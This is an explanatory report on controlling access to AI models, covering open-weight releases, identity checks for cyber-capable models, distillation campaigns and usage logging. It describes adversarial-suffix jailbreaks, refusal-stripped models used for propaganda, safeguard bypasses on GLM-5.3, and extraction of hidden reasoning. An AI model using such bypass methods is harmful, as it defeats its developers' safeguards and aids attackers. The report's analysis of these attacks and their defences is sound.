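Much of the early research used models derived from LLaMA. Stanford researchers trained its smallest version to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They soon took down their public demonstration, partly because it gave false and troubling answers. Another academic team built a chatbot called Vicuna. To respect Meta's licence, they at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, which a user had to add to a copy of LLaMA. Both approved researchers and people who had downloaded the weights from the torrent could do this.

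Safety researchers then used Vicuna. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes a method for finding strings of characters that make a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. The method requires the model's weights because it calculates how small changes to the input would affect the probability of a compliant answer. Strings found using Vicuna often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard as well, although the researchers had no access to those models' weights. OpenAI and Google therefore learned of a weakness in their own products from research on an open model.

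This was a benefit of sharing weights, but not clearly of the leak. University researchers were among those Meta had invited to apply, and the published work does not show that they needed the torrent. Some later work is unconnected to the leak, since Vicuna 1.5 carries the Llama 2 licence that Meta (2023) published on 18 July. The clearest contribution from the leaked files is more modest. Presser found that the poor output people were complaining about came from the settings in Meta's sample code, such as the lack of a repetition penalty, and corrected them.

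Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence work, on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta called the use unauthorised. Both LLaMA and Llama 2 came in that size, so the size does not show which one the researchers used, and the report did not establish how they had obtained their copy. The same month, Meta gave US defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

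One documented case of misuse involves Llama 3, a later model that Meta released openly. In 2025 the security firm Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, was writing propaganda with versions of Llama 3 whose refusals had been removed. CopyCop ran these versions on its own servers, which let it avoid American AI companies that might have noticed and banned its accounts.

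### Meta's move to open release

Llama 2 came out four and a half months after the leak, and its licence allowed most companies to use it commercially. There is no good evidence that the leak pushed Meta into this. In their letter, the senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist already considered open models key to the company's commercial success. Whatever the reason, Meta's decision limits how much harm one can attribute to the leak, because anyone who wanted a model of this kind would otherwise have had to wait only until July.

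Meta kept an access form for the Llama models, *Request Access to Llama Models*, which collects a legal name, date of birth, country, organisation and job title. Meta then emails a download link, as *Getting the models* describes. But Llama is now also available through many other companies, so the form serves more to record who has accepted the licence than to restrict access.

Most developers now either publish their model weights or keep them private, and few prominent ones still reserve them for approved researchers. The closest parallel to LLaMA is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. In November 2024, Google DeepMind began offering AlphaFold 3's weights to academics who applied, for non-commercial use only.

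Meta has both withheld and published the weights of its models. After a period of releasing its new Muse models without weights, it announced in August 2026 that it would focus on open models again, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). That day it published the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under a standard licence that permits almost any use, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). In October it released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that two desktop computers can run it. Meta has not committed to opening every model, and in September it would not say whether it would publish the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3,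 according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### How far behind open weights are in late 2026

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds when a public closed model first reached it. The research institute Epoch AI has its own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applies Epoch's approach to hacking ability. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), run their own tests.

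| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model (China's Kimi K3.1 Pro), 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo), same date | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese models on narrow hacking tasks, 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Barry | Best open-weight model for hacking (China's GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
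| CAISI | China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |

The estimates differ because the tests and the models differ, and because the gap widens every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Even so, all the figures are under a year. A developer that withholds its weights today can expect a comparable model to be available for download within months.

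A few months can still make a large difference in ability. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. By September the gap mattered less for defenders, because GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer. But stronger refusals would have given limited protection, as *BadLlama* showed. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it.

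## Identity checks for access to cyber-capable models in 2026

An AI model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who repair the software and to people who break into it. Open-weight models with this ability now appear within months of the best closed ones, so a developer that keeps its strongest model on its own servers can control who has the ability for only a limited time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered security professionals models with fewer restrictions than the public got, which required them to determine who was a security professional.

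AI companies could not always tell from a request's wording whether its purpose was harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might type before fixing a bug and a thief might type after stealing the code. A filter that blocks this request stops both of them. By August, many defenders were running into high refusal rates on the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

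### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched the programme on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and researchers and teams who needed more permissive models could request an invitation. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August.

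The tiers relax different safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen each request and can block it before the model answers. Others are trained into the model, so that it declines the request itself. When OpenAI introduced Daybreak Blue, it removed the separate screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, for approved users. Trained refusals were harder to remove, so OpenAI trained another version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less and offered it through Daybreak Red.

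OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test that measured the difference on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or turning an ordinary account into full control of a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore gives almost no extra help with these requests, and someone who lied to get it would gain much less than someone who lied to get Red.

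OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to two requests at different levels of access. In the first, a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, which a defender might need to confirm that a repair has worked. GPT-5.5 refused by default but wrote the demonstration for a trusted user. In the second, the user asked the model to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused even for a trusted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tried it on a test server.

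OpenAI has since tied the tiers to particular models. Under OpenAI's late-November rules, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models, but normally leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and the newer 6.1 and 6.2 models. Red reduces refusals on all of these models and includes GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber, launched on 5 November, needs a separate approval. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI first released the model to a small number of customers because of fears that malicious users could use it to make cyberattacks much more powerful.

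### What OpenAI asks applicants to prove

An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check that includes a government document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals can apply only for the Blue tier. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but it now reserves Red for organisations, with a few exceptions that nobody can apply for.

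An organisation applies through one of its administrators. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security expertise, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. Reviewers consider identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large contract does not guarantee approval. Approved organisations may use Daybreak only for internal work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

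OpenAI has tightened account security in stages. From 1 June, individuals using its most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, but they could still use a passkey stored in software. OpenAI later required a physical security key and gave existing users until 1 October to comply. When someone logs in, the website sends a random number, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the device. The signature works only for the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing that a thief can reuse. OpenAI also checks a signed statement from the key that identifies the key's model, and rejects passkeys that can be copied to another device.

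An account holder can still let a colleague in by handing over the key, as with UK Biobank's login codes. But sharing a key with a group of strangers online would be harder than sending them a password.

In May, organisations could either adopt OpenAI's account settings or attest that their staff used phishing-resistant logins. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that API requests come from an approved IP address, so a stolen credential is of little use to someone who cannot also get onto the customer's network.

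The contract makes lying riskier than it was for Facebook's app developers. Under the version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* used in August, an organisation warrants that its application is true and must report any material change. A false statement is a material breach. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and the customer must cover third parties' claims arising from prohibited use, with no cap on its liability. An established security company has much more to lose under these terms than a shell company with no assets, and Kogan's company also had little to lose.

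### Mythos Preview and the people outside the list

Anthropic began with a much shorter access list. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, and gave it to a group of technology and security companies instead of the public (Nolan, 2026). It named the arrangement Project Glasswing.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, in testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find ways to take over computers remotely, and had working attacks the next morning. The company wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had a similar model. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation,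 and gave access to about 40 other organisations. It also offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

People outside the list also gained access. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group on Discord, a chat service, had been using Mythos Preview since the day of the announcement. They had guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, and a person working for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped them. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is strong evidence that they had access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised use through a vendor's environment, and said it had found no sign that the access went further.

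There is much less evidence about what the group did with the model. Its members reportedly said they were curious, which could be checked only against logs of their requests. Their stated motive matters less than how they got in. Anthropic had chosen the organisations in Glasswing carefully, but the group came through a contractor, so this selection did not screen them. A secret web address gives little protection once someone has a login that works there. To keep the group out, Anthropic would have had to verify each person using the contractor's system or keep the model off that system.

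### Anthropic's tiers since October

Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful models for vetted users. At first the program had a single level of access. In an approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told the recipient that it had changed its safeguards to permit "the cyber use cases you described". They would no longer block basic penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) by default.

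On 6 October Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced that arrangement and Glasswing with three tiers. All three include Mythos models. The current tiers at the two companies are:

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
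| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, building attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic's current instructions, *Cyber Verification Program*, require applicants for Defense Access to pass an identity check, describe their security work and have basic account security. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. From 15 December, users will also need phishing-resistant logins and will no longer be able to use long-lived access keys.

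Anthropic asks for evidence of a track record for Red Team Access. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's internal team has to document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

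For some of the other requirements, including background checks on staff, applicants only have to attest that they comply. Anthropic enforces others in software. On its own developer platform, for instance, access stays off until the customer changes the relevant key settings. Each user is someone the organisation has vetted but Anthropic may not have, which is a good reason for the limits of 75 and 25.

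### How a know-your-customer check works

AI companies have borrowed most of the steps of a bank's know-your-customer check, and each one answers a narrow question.

Anthropic first asks applicants for a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, not a photocopy. It may also ask for a live selfie, which can be compared with the photograph on the document. The comparison catches someone using a stolen passport, unless they look like its owner, but not someone paid to apply using their own passport.

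The checker then confirms the applicant's affiliation. A company email address shows that the applicant controls an account there, and a public register can confirm that the company exists. OpenAI and Anthropic require an administrator to submit an organisation's application, so a junior employee cannot enrol the firm alone. These checks do not show that the employer knows about every project its staff will use the model for.

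The third step is to check ownership by following any chain of holding companies to the people behind it. If a man wanted for hacking owns a testing firm through a holding company, the firm's register entry might show only the holding company and a director with a clean record. Anthropic asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. Its instructions do not mention owners, although its reviewers may look them up. Even a full ownership check can miss whoever is paying for the work, as it would have with Kogan and SCL.

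Next, the checker compares the names with sanctions lists, in which governments name people and organisations that others may not deal with. Software does this quickly but makes mistakes. A name transliterated from Russian or Arabic can have several spellings, so an exact search can miss a listed person, while a looser search flags innocent people with similar names. Dates of birth help to distinguish these people from those on the list. Hackers whom no government has identified pass this check easily because they are not on the lists.

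The final step is to repeat the checks, because people change jobs, companies change hands and governments add names to the lists. OpenAI relies partly on organisations to report changes, and withdraws an individual's access if their security settings lapse. It once found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again, without promising to restore access.

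Banks have some advantages over AI companies here. They report suspicious customers to a public authority, which can connect reports from different banks, whereas a person OpenAI has refused can go to Anthropic, which may not know about the refusal unless the companies share names. A payment also has a sender, a recipient and an amount, but a request to find a flaw in a program need not reveal whose computer the user will attack. A bank can sometimes freeze money before it leaves, while an AI company cannot take back an attack tool its model has already written.

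The companies want to keep records because, without them, they would have little to compare with an application after approving it. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data unless they have an exemption. OpenAI warned in April that customers who want no data retained might face limits on its permissive models, especially if they used another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about the user and their purpose.

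### Identity, intent and permission

A know-your-customer check cannot distinguish an honest security tester from a corrupt one with the same employer, certificates and clean record. It makes the corrupt tester easier to find afterwards, but that will do little to deter someone who expects not to be caught or who lives where no court will pursue them. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its measures are not expected to prevent all misuse.

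Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier. The last rule shows the limit of relying on a stated purpose, because it stops only attackers who disclose their intent.

Penetration testers need permission as well as good intent. A well-meaning tester who attacks the wrong company's server still breaks the rules, and a verified passport does not show who owns the server. Testers normally get the owner's written consent. To check it, a model would need to see the document, verify that it is genuine and match it to the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes GPT-6 Cyber as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training should reduce accidents, but a dishonest user could set a scope that includes somebody else's systems.

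### How many people a check gets wrong

No company has published error rates for these programmes, so the figures in this example are invented. If 100 of 10,000 applicants intended harm, and the check stopped 80% of them and wrongly rejected 5% of everyone else, it would admit 20 applicants who intended harm and reject 495 who did not.

| | Refused | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 80 | 20 | 100 |
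| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 people the check refuses, only 80, or 14%, meant harm. Honest applicants outnumber attackers by so much that refusing a small share of them by mistake produces more refusals than correctly refusing a large share of the attackers. Companies should therefore not treat a refusal as good evidence that someone is dangerous.

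The check still helps, since harmful users make up 1% of the applicants but only 0.2% of those admitted. It stops 80 harmful users and mistakenly refuses 495 honest ones, or about six for each attacker stopped. The check therefore does more good than harm if stopping one attacker outweighs refusing six honest people. That is easy to justify for a model that can take over strangers' computers, but much harder for one that explains how a known virus works. If only 10 of the 10,000 applicants mean harm, the same check stops 8 and refuses about 500 honest people, or about 62 for each attacker stopped.

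Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which also changes the result. If each attempt were independent and everyone tried up to three times, only about one honest applicant would still be rejected, but 49 of the 100 harmful ones would get in. In practice the attempts are not independent, because an honest applicant from an unsupported country will fail each time for the same reason, and a reviewer may recognise a forger. Reapplication is safest when the company asks for new evidence instead of repeating the same check.

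The 20 who get in are a serious risk despite their small number, because one attacker can use a model against thousands of systems. This is a good reason to give new users Blue or Defense Access first and to watch how they use it before offering more.

### The US government's part

American officials have also influenced who gets Anthropic's models. When outsiders gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. The Next Web noted that the breach strengthened the case of officials who doubted that Anthropic could control access to its own tools. On 22 June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described Anthropic as still "in limbo with the U.S. government", while OpenAI was making GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive for its vetted customers.

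Access to the next model, Mythos 5.1, also depended on nationality. Until October, only some vetted American organisations could use it, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The new tiers opened it to other applicants, and Anthropic's instructions list passports and national identity cards as accepted documents, with no requirement that they be American.

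Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic does not say what officials look for, whether they can veto an applicant or how long they may take. A rejected applicant may not learn whether the company or the government objected, and so may not know what to change before applying again.

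OpenAI has a separate track for government work. Its August terms limit it to defensive work for an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that the government has validated. Contractors may use it for that work but not for their own corporate security. The terms prohibit offensive operations, even by government users.

### Who should get a head start

The security argument for restricted access is that if the companies that maintain widely used software get a strong model first, they can repair flaws before criminals find them. Their customers then benefit without applying for access. OpenAI says its staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. They reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. A few large companies maintain much of the software that everyone else uses, so Anthropic had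 a sound reason for starting with them.

A head start helps defenders less when open-weight models catch up quickly. Barry estimates a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability, about the same as the six months between Glasswing and Anthropic's wider tiers. Defenders can still do a lot in six months if they use the time for repairs. A small software maintainer who is refused access during that time may soon afterwards face attackers with a comparable model.

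Anthropic could also be accused of favouritism in its choice of partners. A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use clear, objective criteria and eventually to automate the decisions. The objection is reasonable, even though OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same customers. Companies on a private list get an advantage over rivals who were never asked, and outsiders cannot check why those rivals were left out.

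OpenAI has not fully met its own standard. Whether an applicant can strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem is a matter of judgement, and this criterion seems likely to favour well-known firms. GPT-6 Cyber was first offered to a small group of approved customers, much as Mythos Preview had been. If an individual fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. Anthropic's published evidence requirements are clearer, but they favour organisations that already have certificates and clients.

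Independent researchers lose the most under both schemes. They can get the basic tier, which covers much defensive work, but not the tiers meant for building and testing attacks. Someone whom software companies pay for each flaw they find may need to do both. The developers have reason to prefer organisations, which can supervise staff, pay damages and lose a reputation. But a long public record of responsibly reported flaws is better evidence of good conduct than a new company's registration number. Anthropic already accepts credit for a recent discovery as sufficient proof from a testing firm, and it could accept credit for several discoveries from an individual. Researchers who are turned away can use an open-weight model instead, where no developer sees what they do.

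Foreign researchers face further obstacles. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and tells applicants elsewhere that it cannot approve them. It has also been tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for security keys. Such restrictions make sense where a company cannot verify documents, or where a government could force researchers to hand over their findings. But they also exclude honest people for reasons those people cannot change. Hospitals and power stations in those places run much of the same software as American ones. A foreign electricity company that wants Specialized Access to test its own grid has to apply to an American company and accept a review involving the American government. It may not want to describe its weaknesses to that government.

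## Usage logs and the mass copying of model outputs

A developer can still learn something about users who got past its identity checks from what they do with their accounts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training their own models on answers from Claude and ChatGPT. A company can do this without the weights, but it needs so many answers that it has to send a large number of requests, all of which the developer can record.

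### The accusations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply. The report attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

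In a memo to a US House committee the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models* reports that OpenAI relied on an internal review of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about operators it linked to Alibaba. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* puts the activity at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, named seven laboratories. According to CyberScoop's account of the report, the Alibaba operation was the largest Anthropic had measured and peaked at nearly 3 million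 exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took up the accusations in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

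Anthropic described several kinds of evidence. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced details attached to their requests to particular researchers at the company. Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and nearly half of its traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems.

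Together these are better evidence than a large number of requests would be. But Anthropic published its conclusions and one approximate prompt, not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China.

The evidence for Beijing's involvement is weaker. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" but presented no direct evidence of state direction, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A developer's logs also can't show how much the copied answers improved a Chinese model. The agencies gave the most space to DeepSeek, but it accounted for about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted in February.

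None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had dismissed a similar White House accusation in April as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's *Global Times*, quoted an industry expert, Tian Feng, who said that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic and the US agencies agree, but his point does not address the evidence about who controlled the accounts.

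### Ordinary accounts and unusual groups

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts shows why one account on its own might not have attracted attention:

| Anthropic's report | Accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| June | Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million in 45 days | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150, or 26 a day |
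| September | Operators linked to Alibaba | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | Over 3,500 | About 860 that day |

(The June and September reports cover overlapping periods, so their counts should not be added.)

A programmer working with Claude could easily send 26 requests in a morning. The 860 requests on the busiest day amount to about one every 100 seconds, day and night, which would be odd for a person typing into a chat window but normal for a business whose software calls the model automatically. The averages could also combine a few very busy accounts with thousands of quiet ones. A daily limit on each account would probably have blocked some requests on the busiest day but allowed much of the remaining traffic.

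Neither the average volume nor the wording of the prompts looked suspicious. In Anthropic's sample prompt, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst who gives insights with complete reasoning, a request many office workers might make. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Suppose one account in 100 sends a prompt of this kind on an ordinary day. An investigator would then expect about three of 300 unrelated accounts to send one. If 290 of 300 accounts with the same payment details send one, coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

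An innocent common cause could still explain the similarity. A lecturer who sets 300 students the same exercise, on accounts the university pays for, would produce much the same pattern. The investigator therefore has to find out what connects the accounts before calling the connection fraudulent.

### What the log has to hold

Investigators can only link accounts on details that somebody recorded. A useful log of an AI service holds at least the following:

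| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Account and login | Which account sent the request | Who was using it |
| Time | Whether accounts start, stop or change models together | Whether they have an innocent reason to |
| Request and response | What the user asked for and received | What they did with the answer |
| Tool use | Which commands an AI agent ran, and on which systems | Whether the systems' owner had agreed |
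| Payment | Which accounts have the same payer | Whether the payer knew what the users were doing |
| Network data | Which accounts connect from the same place | Whether strangers share that connection |

Logging tool use matters more now that models work as agents. A text-only model's replies are a full record of what it did, but if a model can run commands, the log should also include each command and its result, because the harm may happen on someone else's computer. General guidance from CISA (2025) recommends recording login attempts, full commands and network connections.

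The holder also has to decide how long to keep the logs. OpenAI's standard practice has been to keep requests from customers who connect their own software for up to 30 days to check for abuse. If Anthropic had deleted everything after 30 days, an investigator who began on 5 June would have found nothing from before 6 May and missed the first 14 of the Alibaba campaign's 45 days. Under the consumer privacy terms it published in 2025, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. That helps less with distillation, because the accounts involved can look ordinary and go unflagged.

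Staff who investigate abuse need to read the contents of usage logs, but engineers who maintain the service can usually work with counts and error messages. Whoever holds the logs can restrict access to named investigators and keep a second log of which records they opened and why. Sharing information between companies is harder to arrange. The agencies want developers, cloud companies and resellers to pool what they know, since each sees only part of a campaign. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not specify who would organise this or what legal protection the participants would have.

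A log is also poor evidence if the person under suspicion can edit it. CISA advises sending records to a separate central system, so that an intruder who takes over one machine cannot erase the traces there. A holder can also chain the records together. A hash function H turns any text into a short code that changes completely if one character of the text changes. The code for the nth record, rₙ, covers both that record and the previous code:

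hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

If someone alters record 500, the codes for that record and every later one change. Anyone who saved the latest code before the alteration can recompute the chain and see that the recomputed code doesn't match the saved one.

The chain cannot show that a record was never written. The developer could also rewrite the whole chain without being detected, unless somebody outside the company holds an earlier code. This matters in a dispute with a researcher because the developer usually has the only complete log. A researcher accused of an attack needs their own copy, or a receipt that the developer signed when the request arrived.

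### Researchers who look like attackers

Even a complete, unaltered log shows what a user did but not why. Measuring how often a model gives dangerous answers requires asking for them many times, in many wordings. A test with 1,500 questions, each in 100 variations, produces 150,000 exchanges, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. A researcher may also ask a model to write out its reasoning to check whether the reasoning matches the answer. Anthropic's detection systems look for such requests because a rival could train on the replies.

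Toner (2026) told the US Senate that academics and other outsiders commonly distil the large companies' models in their research, and that people largely see this as legitimate, within limits. An innocent request can also serve a copying campaign. According to CyberScoop, some of the outputs in Anthropic's September report came from users who did not know they were involved. Such a user may ask a sincere question while whoever runs the account wants the answer as training data.

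Companies have acted against researchers on this kind of evidence. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account and reported more. Someone making pirated posters might have sent similar requests, but Midjourney could have used what Southen published to tell the two apart.

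In September 2024 some people tried to uncover the hidden reasoning of o1, then OpenAI's new model, and OpenAI warned them that they could lose access. Ars Technica reported that one of them was Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's rewards for finding flaws in generative AI. He complained that the warning hindered his safety research.

A large company's stated purpose can be as hard to verify as an individual's. Wired reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry and helped improve safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Both accounts could be true, since the same staff could have been testing Claude for safety and learning how to compete with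 it.

Three cases cannot show how common this is. They came to light because the people involved complained publicly, but a researcher who hopes to get an account back has a reason to keep quiet. Other researchers may avoid a topic for fear of a ban, which would leave no record.

### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and 20 colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support.

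They asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that followed the accepted rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect such researchers from losing their accounts. To do this, it could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualified, or give suspended researchers reasons and a fair appeal. A researcher needs both commitments because each protects against only one of the two risks, a lawsuit or a closed account.

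A company copying a model would also claim to be doing research. Independent reviewers could reject an applicant with no project, but they would be as uncertain about purpose as the developer. They could, however, ask for the research plan, the code that processed the answers and the eventual results, none of which a usage log contains. They could also cap the number of exchanges. A dishonest applicant might still get access, but would collect thousands of answers instead of millions before having to account for them.

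In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption that would have let researchers bypass digital locks on AI systems to study their trustworthiness. It concluded that the obstacles to this research came mainly from the companies' control over their own services, which the exemption would not have changed. A company could still close a researcher's account even if the research were legal.

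In 2026 developers mostly offer researchers permission in advance. OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relax safeguards for approved people doing work they have described. A safe harbour would also protect researchers who had never applied. HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. It commits only the firms that adopt it to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

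The copying campaigns have also made things harder for researchers. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because fraudsters had often used those accounts and programmes. In September, the US agencies recommended that developers quietly give suspected distillers worse or altered answers, but tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such change. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing that their answers had been changed.

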